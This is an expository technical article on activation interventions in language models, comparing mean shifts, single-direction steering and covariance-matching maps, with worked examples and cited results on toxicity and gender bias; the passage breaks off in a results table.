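# Mapping activations from one concept class to another, as a test of what drives a model's behaviour

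## Concept classes as distributions of activations

An activation intervention changes the vectors of numbers, called activations, that a language model computes as it runs. People use these interventions for practical purposes, such as making a model write less toxic text, or as experiments to find out which internal quantities affect what the model writes. The best-known interventions add a fixed vector to the activations or subtract one. Another family starts from two sets of texts, such as toxic comments and harmless ones. The researcher records the model's activations for each set, then shifts the whole distribution of one set's activations toward the other's. It is a separate and harder question whether a successful shift shows that the model's behaviour depends on that part of its internal space.

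### From a text to a vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a starting vector to each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Neither overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer ℓ as

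h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′),

where h′ is the vector after attention has made its addition. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token position. The additive form matters for interventions: whatever a researcher adds to an activation at one layer stays in the sum that all later layers take as input, unless one of them happens to cancel it.

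Even a short text produces many large activations. The nine models examined in *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) have 12 to 64 layers, and their activations have 768 to 5,120 coordinates. With only 12 layers, a model produces 240 activations for a twenty-token comment. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers usually choose one layer and reduce each text's activations there to a single vector, a step known as pooling.

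One way to represent a text as a single point is to keep only the activation at its last token. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) does this because only the last position has access to the entire text. Another way is to average the activations over all tokens. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) compares several pooling rules for an intervention against toxicity in the small model Gemma2-2B. Without the intervention, a classifier rated 4.2% of the model's outputs toxic, and the model scored 53.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With last-token pooling, the intervention cut toxicity to 0.5% but lowered the MMLU score to 48.5. With averaging, it cut toxicity to 0.7% and lowered the score only to 51.9. The pooling rule therefore affects both the cloud of points and the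 resulting intervention. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) tests a variant without pooling, which treats up to 16 tokens of each text as separate points.

### Two classes, two distributions

A *concept class* is a set of inputs that share a labelled property. The simplest labels are binary, and here they will mostly be "toxic" or "non-toxic". The labels come from outside the model. Singh and colleagues, for example, use a public collection of online comments that human raters labelled for toxicity.

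The researcher runs every toxic comment through the model and keeps the pooled activation at one layer. The resulting cloud of points is a sample from the distribution of activations on toxic text. The non-toxic comments give a second cloud. The *source distribution* is the distribution for the class the researcher wants to move, in this case the toxic one, and the *target distribution* is the distribution for the class it should move toward.

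Two summaries of a distribution come up constantly. The mean μ is the average activation, the centre of the cloud. The covariance Σ is a matrix that records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together:

μ = E[h], Σ = E[hhᵀ] − μμᵀ,

where E stands for the average over the class. The entries on the diagonal of Σ are the variances of single coordinates. An entry off the diagonal is positive if two coordinates tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. For activations of 768 coordinates the mean has 768 numbers and the covariance 295,296 distinct ones, which is one practical reason why so many methods stop at the mean.

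The *concept region* is the part of activation space where the activations of a concept class usually lie. Researchers have to decide how much of the sparse edges of this distribution the region includes. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, define the region strictly for an image generator. Their "horse" region consists of the activations from all prompts that produce a picture with a horse in it, widened by a fixed distance. They estimate that 89% of the "dog" region lies within that distance of related concepts such as "puppy", compared with 27% for "castle". The castle figure rises to 77% if they take the activations at an earlier step of image generation. A region therefore depends on where in the model the researcher measures it, as well as on the concept and the set of labelled examples.

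### What a direction leaves out

Much work on model internals starts from the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a concept corresponds to one direction in activation space. On this view, the length of an activation's component along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction strengthens the concept. If the toxic and non-toxic clouds differed only in location, not in shape or size, a single vector from one mean to the other would fully describe the difference.

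Clouds can also differ in width. Rodríguez and colleagues found that in Gemma2-2B, single coordinates have different standard deviations on toxic and non-toxic sentences. Correlations can differ too, even when each coordinate has the same distribution in both classes. Suppose one class consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in each coordinate, but the coordinates are positively correlated in the first class and negatively correlated in the second. The vector between the means is zero, and no straight line separates the classes.

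The activations for a class may also form several clusters. Toxic comments include insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups. Makarov points out that if the activations for these lie in different places, a single vector moves them all in the same way, but he does not check whether they lie in different places. The activations may also lie along a curve, as they would if a model placed the days of the week around a circle. Their mean and covariance would then describe them poorly, even if estimated precisely.

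### Do activations form regions?

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) covered the activation spaces of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with thousands of overlapping regions. Each region is a Gaussian cloud with its own centre and ten directions of variation. They fitted the clouds to 100 million activations from ordinary text, without concept labels, and only then looked at which texts fell into each cloud.

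Some regions were narrow and held little more than one word, such as "in", across varying contexts. Others covered a broad theme such as film genres. Neighbouring regions often shared a theme. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate regions that lay close together in a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each of 670 regions shared its theme with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. A concept that people name with one word may thus occupy several regions, while other regions reflect wording more than meaning. Gemma had more narrow regions than Llama, whose regions were mostly broad.

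A method that fits Gaussian clouds will return Gaussian clouds whatever the data look like, so finding regions proves little. The interventions are better evidence. When Shafran and colleagues moved an activation toward the centre of a region, the model's text tended to reflect that region's theme. In most settings this worked better than adding the vector between two class means, though asking for the theme in the prompt worked better still. They also tried to locate specific variables. For the continent, country or language associated with a named entity, the centres alone worked about as well as the full description. But for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%, so an activation's place within its region carried much of the information in that case.

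Specht and colleagues found that many activations don't belong to any clear cluster. Their clustering method leaves a point unassigned if its surroundings are too sparse, and it placed a median of only 45% of tokens in clusters, with about 65% in early layers and 40% in later ones. Many of the clusters grouped tokens by grammar. Neither study started from labelled classes, however, which a class-to-class map requires. Singh and colleagues came closer by comparing 2,000 biographies of men with 2,000 of women in Llama2-7b. They found that activations near each other tended to share the gender label, though the two classes could still overlap considerably.

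### Reading, control and use

Suppose that a researcher has mapped the region for toxic text at some layer. There are three claims one might make about it, and they are easy to run together:

- A classifier can read the concept from the activations: given an activation, it predicts whether the text was toxic.
- The region gives control over behaviour: moving activations into or out of it changes what the model writes.
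- The model uses the region: on ordinary inputs, with nobody intervening, its later computation depends on whether an activation lies there.

It is easiest to show that a concept can be read from the activations. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the label from the activation. An activation with thousands of coordinates carries a lot of information about the text, and because the training does not depend on what the later layers do, the probe may use information that has no effect on the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can also score well by memorising which words occur. Researchers therefore run control tasks in which each word gets a random label.

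*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features a probe relies on also control the model's answer. The probe detected the truth of factual statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was prompted to answer deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into a sum of many candidate features, the researchers ranked features by the weight the probe gives them and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would have given fewer than one. Removing features that were high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked the features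 on one half of the data and removed them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% for features high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only on the probe's. The features that only the probe weights heavily therefore have some effect, but the probe's weights are a poor guide to which features change the answer.

Steering a behaviour with a vector does not establish that the model uses that vector when unaided, either. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into Spanish, when the examples in its prompt are scrambled. The vectors that worked were 77 times (in a Qwen model) and 26 times (in a Llama model) as long as the typical change in activation between a scrambled prompt and a proper one. When scaled down to that typical length, they had almost no effect.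 Transplanting the activation from a proper prompt at the steered layer alone also had almost no effect. An intervention can therefore produce the right output without recreating the activation that the model has when it does the task unaided. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering was strong there, so the results do not show how common this pattern is.

The same paper has good evidence of use in one case. Shih and colleagues trained a model to keep a written record of its state while it followed a sequence of moves. They changed the internal value of one recorded state and left the visible text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model's next step followed from the altered state in 80% and 91% of trials, against about 2% for edits of the same kind elsewhere in the activation. When they changed the upcoming move, the result changed to match, so the model was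 computing with the altered value and not just being pushed toward a particular answer.

A probe can only show correlations, so people intervene to test for causation. An intervention changes the activation while keeping the text and the model's weights fixed, so any difference in the output must come from that change.

### The intervention as a function

An intervention is a function T that takes an activation h and returns a vector of the same length. The researcher applies it during the forward pass, the computation that predicts the next token from the input tokens. The model runs as usual up to the chosen layer, where T(h) replaces h, and the remaining layers use T(h) as their input. The weights do not change, and if T(h) = h, neither does the model's output. For a class-to-class map, the researcher chooses T so that when h comes from the source distribution, T(h) follows the target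 distribution as closely as possible.

That does not specify where and when to apply T. Rodríguez and colleagues fit a separate function at each layer in turn, because changing one layer's activations changes the next layer's input. Singh and colleagues apply theirs at every step of text generation, but only to activations closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. They fit it on the last tokens of complete sentences but apply it while sentences are still being generated. They suspect this mismatch is one reason their method reduces toxicity less than the best alternatives.

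The target distribution does not determine T either. If the activations of two toxic sentences swap destinations, T changes but the resulting distribution is the same. We therefore need another rule for which activation goes where, and Singh and colleagues choose the function that moves activations the least, measured by average squared distance.

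## Shifting the mean, and how it differs from using a single direction

If a map only has to match the averages of two concept classes, the rule of least movement has a simple answer: add the same vector to every source activation. Write μ₁ for the mean of the source distribution, μ₂ for the mean of the target distribution, and d = μ₂ − μ₁ for the difference of means. The *mean shift* is

T(h) = h + d.

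Shifting the mean adds the same vector to every source activation, so that their mean matches the mean of the target activations. This doesn't change the source activations' spread, correlations or any clusters among them.

### Why a constant shift moves activations least

Singh and colleagues prove that no affine map that equates the class means moves the source activations less, measured by average squared distance. Their proof uses Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument gives the same result and also covers nonlinear maps. Let H be a random source activation and T any map with E[T(H)] = μ₂. The displacement T(H) − H then averages d. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Squared length is convex, so

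E‖T(H) − H‖² ≥ ‖E[T(H) − H]‖² = ‖d‖².

The mean shift moves every activation by d, so its mean squared displacement is ‖d‖², the lower bound. Any other map that reaches the target mean exceeds this bound by the variance of its displacements. Suppose the source activations are the numbers 0 and 2, and the target mean is 4. Adding 3 to both gives a mean squared displacement of 9. Leaving 0 alone and moving 2 to 8 produces the same mean, but the mean squared displacement is 18.

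This result is about squared distance, which weights all coordinates equally, whether or not they influence the output, so the shortest move may still do a lot of damage to the text. Matching the means also removes only some of the information about the label. Singh and colleagues build on an earlier theorem that if two classes have the same mean, no linear classifier predicts the label better than a constant guess. A nonlinear classifier still can, as in the earlier four-point example, where both classes already had mean (0, 0).

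Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, arrive at the same vector from a different problem. Their data come in pairs: the same prompt with one response that shows a behaviour and one that does not. For each pair, the difference D between the two activations is the shift that would turn one exactly into the other. They ask which single vector v comes closest to all these shifts. The average squared error splits into two parts,

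E‖D − v‖² = E‖D − E[D]‖² + ‖E[D] − v‖²,

and only the last part depends on v. It vanishes when v = E[D], which is the difference of means. The other part measures how much the pairs disagree about the right shift, and no constant vector can reduce it.

### Adding, removing and reflecting a direction

Single-direction interventions come in three common forms, which Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, write as follows. Here v is any vector, α is the steering strength, s is a vector of length one, and ⟨h, s⟩ is the component of h along s:

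- Addition: h + αv
- Removal: h − ⟨h, s⟩s
- Reflection: h − 2⟨h, s⟩s

Suppose an activation is h = (3, 1) and the direction is s = (1, 0). Adding 2s gives (5, 1), removing the component along s gives (0, 1), and reflecting that component gives (−3, 1). Addition moves every activation the same distance. Removal and reflection move an activation in proportion to the size of its component along s, so they leave it unchanged if that component is zero.

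The table compares these operations with the mean shift when v = d and s points along d.

| Intervention | Activations it moves | Distance moved | Gap between class means afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | source class only | ‖d‖ | zero |
| Adding αd | all | ‖d‖ times the size of α | d, unchanged |
| Removing the component along d | all | the size of ⟨h, s⟩ | zero |
| Reflecting the component along d | all | twice the size of ⟨h, s⟩ | −d, reversed |

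Removing the direction s also makes the class means equal, but it moves both classes and erases all variation along s. Singh and colleagues argue that this is the wrong aim for toxicity, because a model that can no longer tell toxic text from harmless text might write more toxic text.

Reflection reverses the gap between the class means but does not necessarily swap them. If the means lie at 9 and 11 along s, reflection sends them to −9 and −11, far from where either class was. They swap only if their midpoint has no component along s. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that, among affine maps, removal and reflection change the activations least while erasing or reversing, respectively, the linear link between activation and label. Their proof assumes that the activations have mean zero, variance one in every direction and no correlations. For other data, the optimal map must account for the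 mean and covariance, as the erasure method LEACE does.

### Where the vector comes from

The simplest way to get v is to subtract one prompt's activation from that of a contrasting prompt, an approach that Makarov traces to Turner and colleagues (2023). The resulting vector also contains any incidental differences between the prompts, such as wording or length.

Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem. In contrastive activation addition, the version that most of the reliability studies use, both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer at the end. The average of the pair differences equals the difference between the two class averages, so this method gives d. Pairing still helps because it puts the same questions in both classes, so d cannot reflect a difference in topic.

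A third option is to train a linear classifier to tell the classes apart and use its weights as v. Im and Li show what can go wrong with an idealised example in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus one fixed vector. The difference of means recovers that vector exactly. The classifier's weights may point in nearly the right direction, but their length depends on the training procedure. Another method, which takes the direction in which the pair differences vary most, fails here because the differences do not vary.

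They then compared the methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, steering the same layer each time and tuning the strength separately for each method. The difference of means did best on all seven. On refusal, for example, steering with it gave the target answer an average probability of 88%, compared with 79% for the classifier's weights and 64% for the direction of greatest variation. On willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, the figures were 69%, 42% and 47%, in the same order.

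### What makes a mean shift different

A mean shift is addition along one direction, with v = d and α = 1. It therefore differs only in degree from maps that match more of the target distribution. A mean shift matches the mean, other maps also match the covariance, and a full transport map matches the whole distribution. It differs from ordinary steering along the same direction in how far it moves activations, which inputs it applies to, and what counts as success.

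In ordinary steering, the researcher chooses the strength α by looking at the output. In *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) rescale the difference of means to length one and then choose, for each concept, the strength that produces the best-rated text. Makarov found that adding the difference of means at strength 3 removed 76% to 85% of the toxicity in two small models. But strength 3 moves the toxic mean to μ₁ + 3d, or μ₂ + 2d, which is past the non-toxic mean by twice the original gap. Such a result shows that the direction affects toxicity, but not that activations produce harmless text because they have reached the non-toxic region.

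The activations alone determine the length of a mean shift, so a researcher can check whether the shift has worked before the model generates any text. On new source activations, the shifted mean should lie close to the target mean. If it does and the model's behaviour stays the same, the difference in means at that layer was not enough to change the behaviour. A researcher who is free to tune α can respond to the same failure by increasing α, and so learns less from it.

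### Restricting the shift to one class

The full definition of the mean shift has two cases:

T(h) = h + d if h comes from the source class, and T(h) = h otherwise.

Without this restriction, both class means would move by d and the gap between them would stay the same. The optimality result also needs the restriction. If both classes could move and were equally common, moving each halfway would equate the means with half the total squared distance moved. But the means would then meet midway between toxic and harmless, which doesn't help someone who wants harmless text.

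During generation no one has labelled the unfinished sentence, so the researcher needs a rule, or gate, that guesses the class from the activation. Singh and colleagues tried two. To shift biographies of men toward biographies of women, they trained a small neural network that identified the gender correctly in 96.8% of cases. For toxicity, their nearest-mean rule, mentioned earlier, worked better than trained classifiers. It shifts h only if

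⟨h − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2, d⟩ < 0,

so this gate reads the activation along the same direction in which the shift then pushes it. Either gate makes mistakes, and the means then no longer match exactly. The nearest-mean rule also creates a jump. An activation just on the toxic side of the midpoint moves by the whole of d and lands beyond the non-toxic mean, while its neighbour just across the line stays put.

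Singh and colleagues ran the toxicity experiment on GPT-2 Large with and without the gate. Without it, the intervention is a steering vector at strength 1. The gated shift reduced the share of toxic completions from 25% to 16%, and the ungated shift reduced it to 11%. The gate also limited the damage to other text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose on ordinary Wikipedia articles from 22.6 to 22.7 with the gate and to 23.7 without it. There are at least two possible reasons why the ungated version reduced toxicity more. The gate may miss many activations that lead to toxic text, or pushing harmless activations further from the toxic mean may also help.

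Other methods can also use gating. Makarov describes "conditional steering", which adds a vector only when the activation meets some condition. A mean shift, however, includes a gate by definition, because it moves one class onto another.

### The same vector on different inputs

Early studies of steering vectors mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs. They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes. For each dataset they built a vector from many pairs and added it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they recorded the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. The slope of this difference against strength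 measures how well the vector works on each input.

The slope varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets it was negative for almost half the inputs, so adding the vector made the desired answer less likely for those inputs. Part of the variation came from question format. The vector worked better in one dataset when the desired answer was option B, and in another when it was option A, although Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when they built the vectors. They also built vectors under an ordinary prompt and applied them after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt tended to work under the new ones too, but on average less well, especially in Qwen.

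Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would help. They built vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets, using seven kinds of prompt that differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a ready-made answer. They built each vector from 250 training samples and tested it on 500 others, mostly at strength 1. All seven kinds of prompt worked on average, and none was clearly best. But about a third of the test samples moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

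Too little data is unlikely to be the cause. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from different samples of 200 to 500 training activations, and the vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). Vectors from different kinds of prompt worked about equally well, but their similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Several quite different directions can therefore steer the same behaviour, so steering successfully with one of them does not show that the model itself uses that direction.

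The layout of the activations did predict success. A vector worked better if the individual pair differences pointed in roughly the same direction, and if the two classes overlapped little along the line between their means. The first pattern fits the error formula above, because a constant shift suits the data only to the extent that the pair differences are similar. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that a constant vector is too simple to capture behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. But Braun tested only constant vectors, so it is still unknown whether a more flexible map would do better on the same datasets.

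Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer models and 38 datasets. They compared the squared length of the difference of means with the spread inside the classes,

‖d‖² / (Tr Σ₁ + Tr Σ₂),

where Tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Across datasets and layers, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the vector steered the model, and between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model separately. To find out why, they generated artificial activations from a known concept direction plus random other features. The ratio was high when the difference of means pointed along the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A low ratio may therefore be a sign that d has picked up something other than the concept. Both findings are correlations, and Bhattarai and Alhanai note that some third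 factor could produce good separation and good steering alike.

Increasing the steering strength is an imperfect remedy. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering vectors at ordinary strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. Strength 8 shifted the answer scores for almost all of these prompts, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three related methods on up to 36 models and found no improvement in many of them. None of the three methods uses the difference of means between two concept classes.

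None of these studies tests a mean shift in the strict sense. Tan et al. and Braun et al. compute d from questions with an answer attached, then add it to questions that have no answer yet. The activations for these unanswered questions belong to neither class, and the studies use no gate to select which ones to move. The high failure rates show that adding a difference of means does not work equally well on activations it wasn't computed from. A shift applied only to source-class activations might fail less often.

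### Why the difference of means remains a baseline

Despite these failures, the difference of means is hard to beat among methods that need no training. Wu and colleagues tested it on 500 concepts in two Gemma models, for both reading concepts and steering. The reading test measured how often a method scored a text with the concept above a text without it. The difference of means had the highest average, 0.942, followed by trained probes at 0.940. For steering, a language model rated how well each output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English, and the three ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 2. The difference of means scored 0.239, while the probes' weights scored only 0.098. Two vectors can therefore work almost equally well for reading a concept but differ greatly in how well they control it.

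In the same test, features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that ranking, arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

The difference of means does much worse when compared with methods outside this group. In Wu and colleagues' test, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, measuring side effects on knowledge, reasoning and safety as well as the intended effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference of means raised the rating for the concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, while prompting raised it by 0.96 and did less harm to fluency and relevance. A trained intervention that adjusts its strength from token to token raised it by 1.31, but its answers strayed further from the instruction. Every activation method that was more effective than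 prompting also caused more side effects. The advantage of the difference of means is that it kept a relatively large part of its effect with only a few examples.

Prompting is the better choice for someone who just wants the behaviour, but it is less useful for testing what drives the behaviour, because a prompt changes the activations at every layer in many ways at once. A mean shift changes one specified quantity at a chosen layer, so it is the natural baseline for more elaborate maps. If a map that also matches other properties of the target distribution changes the behaviour no more than the mean shift does, the experiment gives no evidence that those properties matter.

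## Matching the covariance as well

A mean shift doesn't change the spread or correlations of the source activations, so the shifted activations can have the target's mean and still land where the target class has almost no activations. An affine map can correct this by multiplying each activation by a matrix before adding a vector. With a suitable matrix, the moved activations have the target's covariance as well as its mean. Singh and colleagues call their version MiMiC, short for "minimally modified counterfactuals".

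Let μs and Σs be the mean and covariance of the source distribution, and μt and Σt those of the target distribution, so that d = μt − μs. The map is

T(h) = μt + W(h − μs), where

W = Σs^(−1/2) (Σs^(1/2) Σt Σs^(1/2))^(1/2) Σs^(−1/2).

Like the mean shift, it applies only to activations from the source class.

### What the matrix does

With a single coordinate, W is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. If the target's is 1 and the source's is 2, an activation 4 above the source mean maps to 2 above the target mean. It is two standard deviations above the mean both before and after.

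With many coordinates, the square root of the covariance matrix takes the place of the standard deviation. Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself and that never reverses a direction, and Σ^(−1/2) is its inverse. The map then works as follows:

- Subtracting μs centres the source activations on zero.
- Multiplying by Σs^(−1/2) "whitens" them, which means that they now have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.
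- Multiplying by the middle factor gives them the covariance Σs^(1/2) Σt Σs^(1/2).
- Multiplying by Σs^(−1/2) again cancels the outer factors and leaves the covariance Σt.
- Adding μt moves the centre to the target mean.

A shorter formula, which whitens the activations and then multiplies by Σt^(1/2), also produces the covariance Σt. But it generally rotates the activations as well as stretching them, which moves them further than necessary. The longer formula gives a symmetric W, which only stretches or shrinks the activations along perpendicular axes.

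If the two covariances are equal, the middle factor is the square root of Σs², which is Σs. The outer factors cancel it, so W is the identity matrix and T(h) = h + d. The mean shift is thus a special case of the full map. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) concludes that steering with the difference of means implicitly assumes equal covariances. That is true if the aim is to match the distributions, but matching only the means requires no such assumption.

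When the covariances differ, the full map adds a correction to the mean shift:

T(h) = h + d + (W − I)(h − μs),

where I is the identity matrix. The correction averages to zero over the source class, but it differs from one activation to the next.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the source activations have mean (0, 0), variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.8. The target activations have mean (2, 0), the same variances and a correlation of −0.8. The source cloud is then a long ellipse that rises to the right, and the target cloud is a long ellipse that falls to the right. The formula gives

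W = [[1.67, −1.33], [−1.33, 1.67]].

This matrix shrinks the source cloud to a third of its width along the rising diagonal, where the source varies a lot and the target varies little. It stretches the cloud to three times its width along the falling diagonal.

The activation (1, 1) is typical of the source class, at 1.05 standard deviations from the source mean. The mean shift sends it to (3, 1), which lies on the rising diagonal through the target mean. The target's standard deviation along that diagonal is only 0.45, so the shifted point is 3.16 standard deviations from the target mean. The full map sends the activation to (2.33, 0.33), which is 1.05 standard deviations from the target mean. Any affine map that matches both mean and covariance preserves this distance, so typical source activations become typical target activations, at least by this measure.

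Matching the covariance as well moves the activations farther. The mean squared distance is 4 for the mean shift and 5.6 for the full map. The extra 1.6 is the variance of the displacements. This variance is zero for a constant shift, which is why, as argued earlier, a constant shift matches the mean with the smallest mean squared distance.

The stretching can also do harm. The point (1, −1) is rare in the source class, 3.16 standard deviations from the mean. The mean shift moves it by 2 units to (3, −1), but the full map moves it by 4.47 units to (5, −3). If the gate mistakenly lets through an activation from another class, or if the source covariance is wrong, the full map can move the activation much too far.

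### Why this is the cheapest map

Other matrices besides W also turn one covariance into the other. In the example, flipping the sign of the second coordinate changes the correlation from 0.8 to −0.8 and does not change the variances. Adding (2, 0) then gives the right mean. But this map sends (1, 1) to (3, −1) instead of (2.33, 0.33), and it moves points by a mean squared distance of 8.

An appendix by Singh and colleagues states that the mean and covariance constraints alone determine W, which the flip disproves. The formula is still right, as Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From Suppression to Repair*, prove by a different route. For any affine map that satisfies both constraints, the mean squared distance is

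‖d‖² + Tr Σs + Tr Σt − 2 Tr(WΣs),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on the choice of W, so the cheapest map makes Tr(WΣs) as large as possible. Every permitted matrix has the form Σt^(1/2) Q Σs^(−1/2), where Q is a rotation or reflection. Exactly one Q maximises the trace, and it gives the formula above. In the example, the trace is 1.2 for the full map and 0 for the flip, which accounts for the distances of 5.6 and 8.

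This proof does not require the activations to follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve generalised to many dimensions. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) cites a stronger result, that no map, affine or not, can match the same mean and covariance while moving the activations a smaller mean squared distance.

If both classes are Gaussian, T is also the optimal-transport map between them. An affine map turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian, and the mean and covariance determine a Gaussian completely, so T maps the source distribution exactly onto the target. Any other map that does this must also match the mean and covariance, so by the previous result it cannot move activations a smaller mean squared distance.

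For other distributions, T is guaranteed to match only the mean and covariance of the target. If the source activations form two clusters and the target activations form three, the mapped activations will still form two. This is one reason to use the Gaussian mixtures discussed later.

The map also differs from the affine maps of Gaintseva and colleagues, who constrain a different covariance, the one between activations and concept labels. For a yes-or-no label, this covariance is the difference between the class means multiplied by a constant, so their constraint does not determine how each class spreads around its mean.

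### Biographies and tweets

Singh and colleagues compared the mean shift with the full map in three experiments, two of which tested classifiers that read a language model's activations. In the first, a classifier predicted a person's profession, out of 28, from a short biography. They took last-layer activations from BERT-base, GPT-2 and Llama2-7b, moved the activations of men's biographies toward those of women's biographies, and trained the classifier on the result.

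They measured gender bias by the gap in true-positive rates. If a classifier correctly classifies 80% of female nurses and 60% of male ones, the gap for nurses is 0.20. The table gives the root mean square of the gaps across professions, with the classifier's accuracy in brackets. The table also includes LEACE, which erases the linear information about gender from both classes.

| Model | No intervention | LEACE | Mean shift | Full map |
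|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
| Llama2-7b | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.133 (79.5%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

The full map reduced the gap by about 40% in BERT and Llama2, while the mean shift reduced it by 9% and 3% respectively. In GPT-2, the mean shift alone reduced the gap by 44%, and the full map reduced it by 58%. Accuracy fell by no more than 1.6 percentage points.

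Covariance matters even to a linear classifier. Equal class means prevent such a classifier from predicting gender across all biographies together, but male and female nurses can still differ on average if people in other professions differ in the opposite way. The covariance of each class depends partly on how far apart the mean activations of its professions are, so matching it may remove some of these differences.

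Singh and colleagues tested whether biographies with similar activations still tended to share a gender label by finding the 128 nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 biographies. After the full map, about 52% of neighbours had the same label, which is close to chance, while the mean shift left more clustering. Singh and colleagues also prove that the full map equalises the average squared distance within a class and between classes, whatever the distribution. But the proof requires only equal means and equal total variance, so a mean shift combined with a uniform rescaling would satisfy it too. The results for near neighbours are better evidence that the rest of the covariance matters.

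In the second experiment, matching the covariance as well did not help. The data were tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with positive or negative sentiment inferred from their emojis. Singh and colleagues built ten subsets, each with equal numbers of both dialects and both sentiments. Across the subsets, the share of positive tweets rose from 50% to 95% in African-American English and fell from 50% to 5% in Standard American English. The researchers moved the Llama2-7b activations of the Standard American English tweets toward those of the African-American English tweets and trained a sentiment classifier.

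Without an intervention, the gap in true-positive rates grew with the imbalance, from 0.064 to 0.193. In the most skewed subset, the mean shift lowered the gap to 0.069 and the full map lowered it to 0.086. The mean shift left a smaller gap than the full map in seven of the ten subsets, though most of the differences were small.

In the most skewed subset, 95% of the source tweets were negative and 95% of the target tweets were positive. Accuracy there fell from 91% to 65% under both maps, according to the paper's appendix. The dialect means also differed greatly in sentiment, so moving one class onto the other removed much of the sentiment information the classifier used. Matching the covariance does not separate the intended concept from another property that varies with it.

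In both experiments the researchers trained a new classifier on the altered activations, and the language model produced no text. The results therefore show what a classifier can read from the activations, but they do not test whether the language model itself uses the covariance.

### Toxic text

The third experiment, the toxicity test on GPT-2 Large, did change a model's output. Singh and colleagues applied both maps while the model continued 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt they sampled 25 completions of up to 20 tokens and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. They measured fluency by the completions' perplexity under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. They also measured the altered GPT-2 Large's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity is better in both cases.

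| Intervention | Toxic completions | Perplexity of completions | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean shift, with gate | 16% | 28.0 | 22.7 |
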